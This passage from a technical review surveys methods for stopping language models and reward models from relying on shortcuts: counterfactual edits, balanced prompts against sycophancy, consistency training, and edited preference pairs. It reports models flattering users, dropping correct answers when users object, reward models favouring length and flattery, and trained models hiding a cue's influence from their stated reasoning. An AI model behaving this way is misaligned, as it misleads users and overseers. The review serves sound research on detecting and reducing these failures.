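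Joshi and He give a more general explanation for the mixed results. Suppose two intended features both affect the label, and the editor always flips the label by changing the first. The second then appears equally often with both labels, just like "horror", and a linear model gives it no weight. Editing therefore removes the correlation between the label and whatever the editor leaves alone, including features the model should use. Joshi and He prove that if the edits cover too little of the intended signal, a simple linear model trained on the edited data does worse than one trained on the unedited data.

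They checked this by sorting the edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing single words and changing negation. RoBERTa trained on 700 original pairs and 700 revisions made by insertion scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on changes of negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs scored 69.3% on the same negation changes. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they included more types of edit in a dataset of the same size.

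Better pretraining seems to reduce the benefit. BERT scored about the same on MNLI with all the edits as with ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower (70.0% against 73.8%). Training data that makes intended features uninformative does more harm to a model that has already learned many of them from pretraining.

### How much balance is possible or desirable

Meanwhile, researchers disagreed about what a balanced language dataset should look like. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed that in a task requiring language understanding, no feature should predict the label on its own. Even the word "amazing" shouldn't predict a positive review, because it can be negated ("not amazing") or sarcastic, and a competent reader takes the context into account.

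They also showed why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and a writer who produces a negative text containing "amazing" throws it away with probability $r$ and starts again. Among the texts with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is

$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{"amazing"})=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

At $r=0.2$ this is 56%, regardless of how many texts the writer produces. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier for both the auditor and the model to detect.

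Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, objected that when single words are balanced, a model can still use pairs of words as shortcuts. Suppose the training texts are "very good" and "not bad" (positive) and "very bad" and "not good" (negative). No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and then get "not very good" wrong. They also argued that balancing pairs, then triples, and so on up to whole texts would leave the model nothing to learn.

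The same thing happens with claims. Take four of them:

| Claim | True? |
|---|---|
| The Danube flows into the Black Sea | Yes |
| The Danube flows into the Adriatic | No |
| The Po flows into the Adriatic | Yes |
| The Po flows into the Black Sea | No |

Each river and each sea appears once in a true claim and once in a false one, as Gardner and colleagues would want. The combination of river and sea determines whether the claim is true, so a developer who also balanced those combinations would have to label the same claim both true and false. She can still balance the wording, but she has to decide which features are part of it and which are part of the question. In the crossed prompt set, truth is independent of every combination of wording features but still depends on the claim itself.

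Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that balancing a dataset removes useful defaults. People rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone is happy to receive a gift, and often have to, because texts leave so much unstated. A model trained on data in which gifts no longer predict happiness loses that guess for cases where it knows nothing else. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer to give models more context and let them abstain or ask questions when the context isn't enough.

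Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that the dispute mixes up two properties. A feature is uninformative if it doesn't predict the label in the data. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature wouldn't change the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the opinion, so "pizza" is a shortcut worth removing. If writers use negation exactly half the time, whatever their opinion, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the opinion on its own, but changing either one reverses it. Correlations alone can't distinguish these cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge about the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features researchers call spurious do affect the label, and a model should not ignore those.

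Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the invariance that a developer wants from the model. If $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been with the shortcut set to $z$, the model $f$ should satisfy

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'.$$

Checking this directly requires edited texts, but it has consequences that can be tested on ordinary data. These depend on how the label and the shortcut came to be correlated. If the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the words, the model's output should be independent of the shortcut among examples with the same label. If the text determines the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the shortcut, the output should be independent of the shortcut across all examples.

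Training a model to meet the wrong condition can do harm. On the original 1,000 prompts, a model that checks every claim perfectly confirms 90% of confident users' claims and 10% of hesitant users' claims, so penalising that difference would penalise correct answers. On the balanced prompts, the same model meets both conditions, so the developer doesn't need to know which one applies.

### Edited pairs as an experiment

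A review and its revision form a block of two that differ in one treatment. The original reviews supply 1,707 different settings of the other factors. For the shortcuts, this largely answers the classical objection to varying one factor at a time, which is that the result may hold for only one setting of the others.

The objection is stronger for the features the model is meant to learn. An editor who changes one cue to the reviewer's opinion leaves the others constant, and Joshi and He's results show that a model can fail to learn those unedited cues. The data also contain few examples that combine edits, such as adding a negation and replacing an adjective, so a model can learn that "not" means negative without learning that it reverses what follows.

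The workers chose how to flip each label, and their favourite methods became new shortcuts. A developer could instead assign each writer a type of edit at random and ask for some edits of the same type that leave the label unchanged. For example, writers would insert "not" into some sentences where it creates a contradiction and others where it doesn't.

Edits that keep the label would also prevent a model from combining a word like "horror" with signs that a review has been revised. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, "horror" predicts a negative opinion in the original reviews and a positive one in the revisions, so a model that can recognise revisions can still use the word to predict the label, much as it could combine a writing team's style with confidence and expertise. Kaushik and colleagues had a similar concern, and found that BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of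 the time.

Gardner and colleagues reach the same recommendation. They prove that, under strong assumptions, edited texts are free of single-feature shortcuts if the edits flip the label half the time, regardless of which features they change. They also examine two existing sets of edited texts. In yes/no questions, where edits flipped the label somewhat less than half the time for a typical word, almost no word still predicted the answer after editing. In film reviews, where edits always flipped the label, the edited texts had as many predictive words as the originals.

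### Prompts in which the user's opinion carries no information

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, built a dataset very close to the balanced set of claims. They turned labelled texts from 17 public datasets into claims such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". In each prompt, a user with a random name, age and university agreed or disagreed with the claim, independently of whether it was true, and then asked for the model's view. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models, which have 8 to 540 billion parameters, on five parts of this data to one part ordinary instruction data.

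Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user gave no opinion. When the user agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. After fine-tuning, the larger models rejected nearly all the sums whatever the user thought, although the training data contained no arithmetic. On questions about politics and philosophy, which have no right answer, the models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. That reduction is modest, since the step from 8 to 62 billion parameters alone had raised this rate by 19.8%.

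The training worked reliably only after Wei and colleagues removed the claims that each model got wrong when asked without a user opinion. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. In a balanced set, the user's opinion doesn't predict the right answer even for these claims, so they shouldn't teach the model to follow it. But the right answers look random to a model that can't judge the claims, and training on such answers can have side effects.

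The smallest model ended up agreeing with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that it was too small to know which claims were true, but it may instead have learned a shortcut from the wording. They describe forming true claims in the data with "is" and false ones with "is not". If that pattern held throughout, a model could do well by agreeing unless it saw "not", and it would then agree with every sum. The larger models evidently learned a better rule.

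In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead. They added a made-up majority opinion ("90% of people choose X") to exam questions that was right in half the prompts and wrong in the rest. Training on this cue alone raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy under misleading cues from 70.1% to 83.3% on subjects it hadn't trained on.

However, the model also became better at answering questions without any cue, so it is hard to judge from its accuracy under misleading cues how much it relies on them. The difference between its accuracy with a right cue and with a wrong one is more informative, and the table shows this difference for 246 validation questions. The authority cue cites research or experts in support of an answer, and the distraction cue adds irrelevant information.

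| Right-cue accuracy minus wrong-cue accuracy (points) | Majority (trained) | Authority | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B after | 3.9 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B before | 8.0 | 9.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B after | 9.6 | 15.4 | 7.8 |

The smaller model relied less on all three cues, while the larger model relied less only on the distraction cue. The small changes may be noise because there were so few questions.

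The reward may partly explain these uneven results. A correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus $\gamma_1$ if the cue is wrong. A wrong answer loses $\gamma_1$ if it follows the cue and $\gamma_2$ if it goes against a correct cue. Suppose there are two options, the cue is right on half the prompts, and the model has no idea which option is correct. Following the cue then earns $(1-\gamma_1)/2$ on average, and going against it earns $(1+\gamma_1-\gamma_2)/2$. Wang and colleagues write that the best policy must ignore the cue, but for an unsure model that is true only if $\gamma_2=2\gamma_1$. If $\gamma_2$ is smaller, the model does better by always going against the cue. Using equal numbers of prompts with right and wrong cues is therefore not enough if the two groups are rewarded differently. Giving the same reward for every correct answer and no penalties would have avoided the problem.

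### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Unlike the methods above, consistency training doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, in which a model first answers a question without a cue. The researchers then add a cue, such as the user's favoured answer, and fine-tune the model to give its earlier response, including its reasoning. This changes the shortcut and keeps the question, the reverse of the edits in Kaushik and colleagues' work, which changed the intended feature.

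Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo against one kind of cue and tested it on nine kinds across seven question-answering tasks. Biased reasoning fell by 86% for the trained cue on new tasks and by 37% on average for the other cues. The training targets are the model's own answers to prompts without the cue, so the method can't make the model more accurate than it was on those prompts.

A model trained to reproduce its uncued response also learns not to mention the cue, and it may keep quiet about a cue that still influences it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, published a method in June 2026 that avoids training on the wording of the response. They sample many responses to the question with and without the cue, and compare how often the model picks the cued answer. If $p_x$ is this rate with the cue and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$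 the rate without it, a response to the cued prompt earns

$$-(p_x-p_{\mathrm{ref}})\,(T-p_x),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response picks the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't. With rates of 40% and 5%, following the cue earns $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$ and resisting it earns $+0.14$. Once the rates match, both earn nothing.

They compared rate matching with Chua and colleagues' method on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, training on one cue and testing on six. Chua and colleagues' method reduced the influence of the trained cue more. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only rate matching reduced the average influence for GPT OSS. When a cue changed an answer, both models mentioned the cue much less often after training with Chua and colleagues' method. Rate matching mostly preserved these mentions, except for the trained cue on GPT OSS.

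Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for the older method, but it sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total. It therefore suits a developer with few prompts and plenty of computing power.

### Right cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

The evaluations of these methods used cues that named a wrong answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (October 2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, reported results for cues that named the right one. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The methods were Chua and colleagues' method, rate matching, one that matches the model's internal activations with and without the cue, and one that does the same for its attention patterns.

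Every method made both models follow wrong suggestions less often. On Gemma, rate matching and Chua and colleagues' method each removed at least three quarters of the effect, and the other two methods removed about half. The models also followed right suggestions less often. Gupta and colleagues took the questions that a model got wrong without a cue and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two decreases differed by at most 7 percentage points.

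The position of the cue also mattered. Training always put the suggestion before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal states removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Varying the position during training made Chua and colleagues' method work at the end too, though on Llama it then worked only half as well at the beginning. The classical objection applies in full here, because the original training data varied whether the cue appeared but not where.

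Gupta and colleagues had previously identified a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) through which cues influence the answer. In the trained models, they reset these heads to their values without a cue, which corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Training seems to have weakened the cue's influence without removing the mechanism behind it.

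It isn't obvious that a model could do better with suggestions like these. "I believe the answer is B" looks the same whether B is right or wrong, so the model can judge the suggestion only from the information it has about the question. If it has too little information to answer correctly, it may also have too little to recognise the right answer when someone suggests it.

Gupta and colleagues tried to teach the difference by using the correct labels. They kept training examples where the model's own answer was right, corrected the target where the model was wrong and the cue was right, and dropped examples where both were wrong. On Gemma, both kinds of suggestion kept more of their influence. In the remaining examples, the cue was right whenever the model's own answer was wrong, so training would encourage a model that can detect its own uncertainty to follow the cue whenever it was unsure.

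### The cells that are missing

Ignoring a cue doesn't reduce accuracy if the cue is uninformative in use as well as in training, but a user's tone can be informative. In the opening example, a model that knew 80% of the facts could have scored 90% by following the user's tone. If real users are also right that often when they sound confident, training on balanced prompts loses those ten points but makes the model safer when confident users are wrong. The developer may well want that, but she may also want the model to listen to a user who has good evidence.

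To see what the data can teach, let $R$ be $+1$ when the prompt contains good evidence for the user's view and $-1$ when it contains only the opinion. Let $C$ now be $+1$ when the user endorses the claim and $-1$ when the user rejects it. The model's tendency to confirm is

$$s=aT+(b+dR)\,C.$$

If every training prompt contains a bare opinion, $R$ is always $-1$, and the data determine only $b-d$. Balanced prompts push this difference to zero. But a model that ignores all users' opinions ($b=d=0$) fits the training data as well as one that gives weight to opinions backed by evidence ($b=d=1$). The 900 matching prompts leave the same tie, and only data from new cells can break it.

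| What comes with the user's opinion | Share of users who are right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| A quotation that has no bearing on the claim | 50% |
| A quotation from a reliable source that supports the opinion | 90% |

The middle row is meant to stop the model from trusting anyone who quotes something. The last row needs to include some users who are wrong, or the model could stop checking claims whenever a source appears. The developer also has to choose evidence that will remain reliable in use. A user's claim to be a doctor would be a poor choice, since anyone can type it.

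Gupta and colleagues cite Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion. Preference training that included both resisting and accepting could teach it when to accept. Wang and colleagues' balanced training is a weaker test of this, because nothing in their prompts showed when the majority deserved trust. Compared with no cue, a correct majority cue raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 5.1 points before training but lowered it by 2.5 points afterwards. A correct authority cue raised accuracy by 3.3 points before training and by 8.6 points afterwards.

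Another option is to tell the model which features count. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, call this Focus Instruction Tuning. Each training example comes with an instruction to focus on one feature, ignore another, or both. The target is the true label if the instruction is to focus on the task or ignore a shortcut, and the label associated with the shortcut if the instruction is to focus on the shortcut. In their synthetic datasets, the shortcut is independent of the true label, so the model can't satisfy both kinds of instruction with one rule.

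The instruction serves as $R$, and the training data contain both of its values. Lamb and colleagues report that the method works on sentiment analysis, sentence inference and question answering, and that it extends to features the model never saw in training. In one of their examples, a model must work out whether a man or a woman asked a technical question at an engineering job interview, and an instruction to ignore gender leads it to use the text instead of the stereotype. The method moves part of the designer's work from training to use, since someone still has to know which shortcut to name. It also teaches the model to follow a shortcut on request, so a developer would have to decide whether to let users give such instructions.

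## Trials that edit the responses in preference data

Editing a prompt can stop the user's tone from predicting reward, but it does little about length, lists or flattery, which are properties of the response. Since 2024, several groups have tried to weaken these shortcuts by changing the responses in preference pairs. Some only move a response to a different prompt. Others ask a language model to change one quality of a response and nothing else, which is harder.

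### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Both responses in an ordinary preference pair address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner without taking the prompt into account. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds pairs on which ignoring the prompt fails. Shuffling the dataset twice gives each prompt four responses written for other prompts, in addition to its own two. These six responses form 15 pairs. One is the original pair, which keeps its label. Eight pair one of the prompt's own responses with one from another prompt, and the prompt's own response is always labeled the winner. The remaining six pair two responses from other prompts and are labeled ties.

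The design changes whether a response is relevant without changing its text, so the developer doesn't have to write anything. Every response wins four of the new pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. These pairs therefore exactly balance length, formatting and every other property of the text alone, including properties that nobody has listed.

Among relevant responses, however, quality and style stay aliased. Let $R$ be 1 for a relevant response and 0 for a borrowed one, and let $A$ be $+1$ if the response has some attractive feature, such as a list, and $-1$ if it doesn't. Consider a reward model with the score

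$$r = R\,(g + cA),\qquad g>c>0.$$

This reward model ranks every relevant response above every response borrowed from another prompt and scores all borrowed responses equally, so it ranks all the new pairs correctly. It also prefers lists whenever both responses are relevant. Liu and colleagues prove that their pairs remove the effect of "context-free" features, but the bonus for lists depends on the prompt through $R$ and can survive. The pairs also can't remove a preference for agreeing with the user, because agreement depends on the prompt too. For example, a response confirming that the Danube flows into the Black Sea is irrelevant to a prompt about the Po.

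The method did better in practice than this rule suggests, at least for length. The researchers started with 700,000 pairs from the RLHFlow mixture and trained a reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They ran it on half of the new pairs and kept about a third of those, the ones where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the total to 2.4 million pairs. Training on this set raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose on difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%) but fell on reasoning (94.6% to 90.6%).

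They then used each reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, and trained Gemma on those choices with DPO. The comparison included ODIN, which leaves the data unchanged and gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length. Win rates come from AlpacaEval, and the length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long.

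| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.5% | 41.1% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 8.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 8.44 | 1,722 |

Most of the gain over the standard model appears only after correcting for length, as one would expect if the main effect was to stop rewarding padding. The ties made hardly any difference, perhaps because the pairs of relevant and borrowed responses already balance every property of the text.

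Liu and colleagues also created a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred responses. They then had the reward models choose the best of 8 or 64 responses, some of which had the phrase added at random. The model trained on borrowed responses chose responses with the phrase less often.

The assumption that a losing response is still better than an irrelevant one is weak for the part of the data that concerns safety, where a response may have lost because it helped with something harmful.

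### One quality at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) edit the intended features instead. Their method, Crome, uses a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to name five qualities that matter for a response, such as factuality or relevance. Gemini then rewrites the preferred response to be worse in one of these qualities and the rejected response to be better in one, changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better of the two is labeled as preferred.

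The factors here are the five qualities, and Gemini varies one at a time from thousands of different starting texts. The instruction is supposed to hold everything else fixed, but a clearer explanation also tends to be longer, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that edits drag such features along. To counter this, they take the same two texts, attach an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. The loss on a tie is

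$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest at $\Delta=0$ and equals the average loss from labelling the pair by coin flip, as in the tied-pair theory. These ties have the weakness of RRM's, since a model can be indifferent to length in irrelevant responses and still reward it in relevant ones.

The researchers started with about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and generated roughly eleven times as many new ones. They filtered these much as Liu and colleagues had, ending with about 3.5 times the original number. They also trained RRM on the same data. The table gives accuracy for reward models based on Gemma-2-9b-it that compare two responses directly. reWordBench consists of RewardBench pairs altered in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, typos and extra punctuation.

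| | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | RewardBench: safety | RewardBench: reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

On new pairs from the training source, the three are nearly equal, so an ordinary held-out test would not have shown the improvement. RRM's effects on safety and reasoning have the opposite signs from those in its own paper. The two studies used training data of different sizes and from different sources, so gains in one category may not carry over to another dataset.

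Crome's lead over RRM was smaller with other base models. With Qwen2.5-7B, Crome was 1.1 points ahead on RewardBench but behind on difficult chat questions. Part of the lead also came from what Gemini had learned about good responses. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, edited the responses, the lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench.

Srivastava and colleagues prove, for an idealised linear model, that the error depends only logarithmically on the number of possible shortcuts. The proof assumes that changing a quality leaves the shortcuts unchanged, but the actual edits change some shortcuts too. If the assumption held, the result would be a strong reason to edit qualities rather than shortcuts, because a developer can list five qualities more easily than a thousand shortcuts.

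Every kind of tie tested improved on editing the qualities alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench, while ties between *relevant* responses did best on reWordBench. To make the relevant ties, a language model rewrote the rejected response to match the content of the preferred one without changing the style. The reWordBench result fits the aliasing argument, since only a tie between relevant responses contradicts a model that rewards style in relevant responses. These ties are harder to make because the rewritten content never matches exactly.

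The researchers used Crome to choose the best of several responses from Gemma, but didn't train a policy on its scores. With 32 responses to choose from, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better than RRM's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%, with ties in the rest. On a test of harmful requests, Crome's choices were harmful less often than those of the other reward models, but Crome's rate of harmful choices rose from 32% with two responses to choose from to 39% with 32.

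### Adding the shortcut to the losing response

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* studies five shortcuts: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To measure reliance on each one, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a response to strengthen that feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that GPT-4o's editing habits would affect both texts. People judged 100 such pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair.

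Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork collection, scored the version with more of a given feature higher in over 60% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 89.5% for lists to 47.5% for jargon. Their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. People like lists too, so the difference was only about 13% for lists. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was $+0.36$ for a reward model and $-0.12$ for people.

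To correct this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* takes pairs in which neither response has the feature and uses GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. The preferred response is unchanged and keeps its label. The researchers then fine-tuned already trained reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in two cases with 250 ordinary examples mixed in. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed, but results differed widely between features. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the last column.

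| Feature | Preference for the version with more of it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. Before this training, the models favored flattery and lists no more often than people did, and the training lowered their rate below people's. A developer may want a model that favors flattery less than people do, but probably not one that penalizes useful lists.

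The design makes this kind of overcorrection likely. The new pairs are all conflict pairs, and they made up most or all of the fine-tuning data, so the feature predicted the losing response almost perfectly. In every edited pair, the losing response is also the worse one, the one with the feature, and the one GPT-4o rewrote. Rewriting both responses in the training data, as was done for the measurements, would have removed the last of these differences. Adding the feature to both responses in some pairs, and only to the preferred response in others, would have separated the feature from quality.

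### Separating length from content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) varied length and content separately. They took 50,000 RLHFlow pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write variants that either changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler, or changed the content at the same length, for example by replacing details. This produced about 945,000 edited pairs.

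They next looked for pairs in which length had decided the outcome. They set the original labels aside, had a 3-billion-parameter model (OpenLLaMA-3B) choose between the responses, and checked whether its choice changed when only the length did. In 47% of pairs, the choice changed in more than half of the comparisons. For these pairs, they cut the longer response to the length of the shorter one and labelled the originally shorter response as better. They also added pairs in which a response is labelled better than a version of itself with the same length but worse content. The final set had 412,286 pairs.

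Length can't explain the labels in such pairs, which is an advantage over deleting data. But the new labels depend on a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B. The original label favoured the longer response, perhaps because it was better, and the method reverses that label whenever the model's preference changes. In the second kind of pair, which makes up about half of the set, the edited text is also always the rejected response, so the editor's style is confounded with bad content.

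Kim and colleagues retrained an existing reward model on this data, then used the retrained model to train a policy with reinforcement learning. They also rebuilt ODIN on the same base model. The second column below covers Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response. The win rates are against Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Reward model | RewardBench | People preferred the shorter | Policy: length-controlled win rate | Policy: plain win rate | Policy: average length |
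|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| After retraining | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

All three reward models score at about chance on RewardBench. Retraining removed a strong tendency to pick the longer response, but the retrained model's choices on the Arena pairs were close to random. The policy's improvement is therefore surprising. Brevity alone doesn't explain it, since ODIN's policy wrote equally short responses and lost far more often. Perhaps the reward model learned to recognise the kinds of damaged content in its training pairs, which helped a weak policy that often produced such content. The result needs repeating with a reward model that is clearly better than chance.

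### Using edits to reweight existing pairs

Edited responses can also serve only as a test, with the training pairs left as they are. In DynaCF, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, fixed rules remove surface features from the preferred response: they strip formatting, cut repetition and tone down confident wording. The rules keep all the numbers in mathematics and code. During training, the current model scores the original and edited versions against the same rejected response. If $m$ is the original score difference and $m^{\mathrm{cf}}_k$ the difference after edit $k$, the pair's sensitivity and weight in the loss are

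$$s=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\big|m-m^{\mathrm{cf}}_k\big|+\mu\,\mathbf 1[m^{\mathrm{cf}}_k<0]\Big),\qquad w=\max(0.1,\;1-s),$$

where $K$ is the number of edits and $\mu$ an extra penalty for edits after which the rejected response wins. If removing the formatting lowers a lead of 2.0 to 1.4, the pair counts for 0.4 of its normal weight.

The method reweights existing pairs and adds no new ones. Pairs that the model gets right through surface features count for less, and conflict pairs, in which the preferred response is the plainer one, presumably keep more of their weight. If the data contain no conflict pairs, reweighting can't supply them. The method also misses shortcuts that its rules don't cover, and features of the rejected response.

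The researchers trained Qwen3 reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the HelpSteer3 human preference dataset. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 74.2% for the larger one. The gain was greatest on the hard part of the benchmark, where style favours the wrong response. The smaller model's accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, so style no longer misled it on balance, but it did no better than chance. RewardBench scores rose by 2.3 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger. Training cost about 12% more.

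Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's RM-Bench accuracy to 66.4%, below that of ordinary training. Accuracy rose steadily as Liu and colleagues recalculated the weights more often. An untrained reward model has no shortcuts yet, so its sensitivity is weak evidence of which pairs will later give it one. This is a problem for methods that rank pairs by a model's sensitivity to them, but not for a balanced dataset, whose guarantees don't depend on the model.

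In another variation, the edited pairs also served as training examples, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points averaged over three benchmarks. Crome's results suggest that edited pairs can still be good training data. But crude rules can damage a good response, and training the model to rate a damaged response highly is worse than using it as a rough test. DynaCF's weights may also produce some of their gains by limiting overconfidence, because pairs with large score differences tend to have large changes in them too. A comparison with weights based on the score difference alone would test this.

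### Changing the model instead of the data

Another approach keeps the preference pairs unchanged and modifies the reward model or the loss. ODIN gives the reward model a separate output for length, a second method subtracts a length penalty during DPO, and a third penalises any dependence between the reward and a chosen feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, point out that all three require the developer to name the shortcut in advance. Such penalties take little effort and don't require editing the responses, but they can also remove part of the reward for real quality, because complete answers are longer on average.

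Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, which doesn't need a named shortcut. It splits the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into two parts, $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$, and calculates the reward from $z^c$ alone. Training fits a second output to predict the preference from $z^{nc}$, while adjusting the representation to make that prediction fail. Another loss term limits how much information $z^c$ can hold, and a last one requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, so that the model can't discard unwanted information.

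The researchers trained the reward model on mathematics problems and HH-RLHF, using 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and then trained policies by reinforcement learning. They report higher accuracy than earlier reward models, better policies, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

It isn't clear why the split should put shortcuts in the right part, since the preference labels are the only evidence about what belongs in $z^c$. If longer responses usually win, length predicts the label, and the second output pushes it out of $z^{nc}$ just as it would push out correctness. The limit on information in $z^c$ may then remove length as redundant, but it could equally remove an intended feature that is harder to represent. If a shortcut and an intended feature are perfectly correlated, no objective can tell them apart without a further assumption. Changing the model can make better use of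 the conflict pairs already in a dataset, but adding more requires changing the data.

The direct comparisons modestly favour altered data. RRM beat ODIN by 4.2 points on length-controlled win rate but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench. The gap was larger in Kim and colleagues' test, but the reward models there performed close to chance. In both comparisons, researchers were testing their own data method. The two approaches can also be combined, for example by training a model like CausalRM on balanced pairs.

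### When neutral text carries the signal

All the edits above change something a reader could see. The OLMo 3 experiments suggest that such edits aren't always enough. DPO made that model much more likely to abandon correct answers when users objected, although the preference data contained no visible examples of this behaviour.

The labels even look exemplary. Blank and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's position. Endorsement was about equally rare among preferred and rejected responses, at 5.9% and 6.4%. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. A developer who audited these labels as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did would find nothing to correct, and one who edited the responses for agreement would have almost nothing to edit.

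The explanation lies in who wrote the responses. Suppose model $C$ writes every preferred response and model $R$ every rejected one, and they give a response $y$ the probabilities $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$. Someone who sees two responses in random order can use Bayes' rule to work out which is the preferred one:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)}=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

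This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $\ln(p_C/p_R)$. Putting that reward into the formula for DPO's best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

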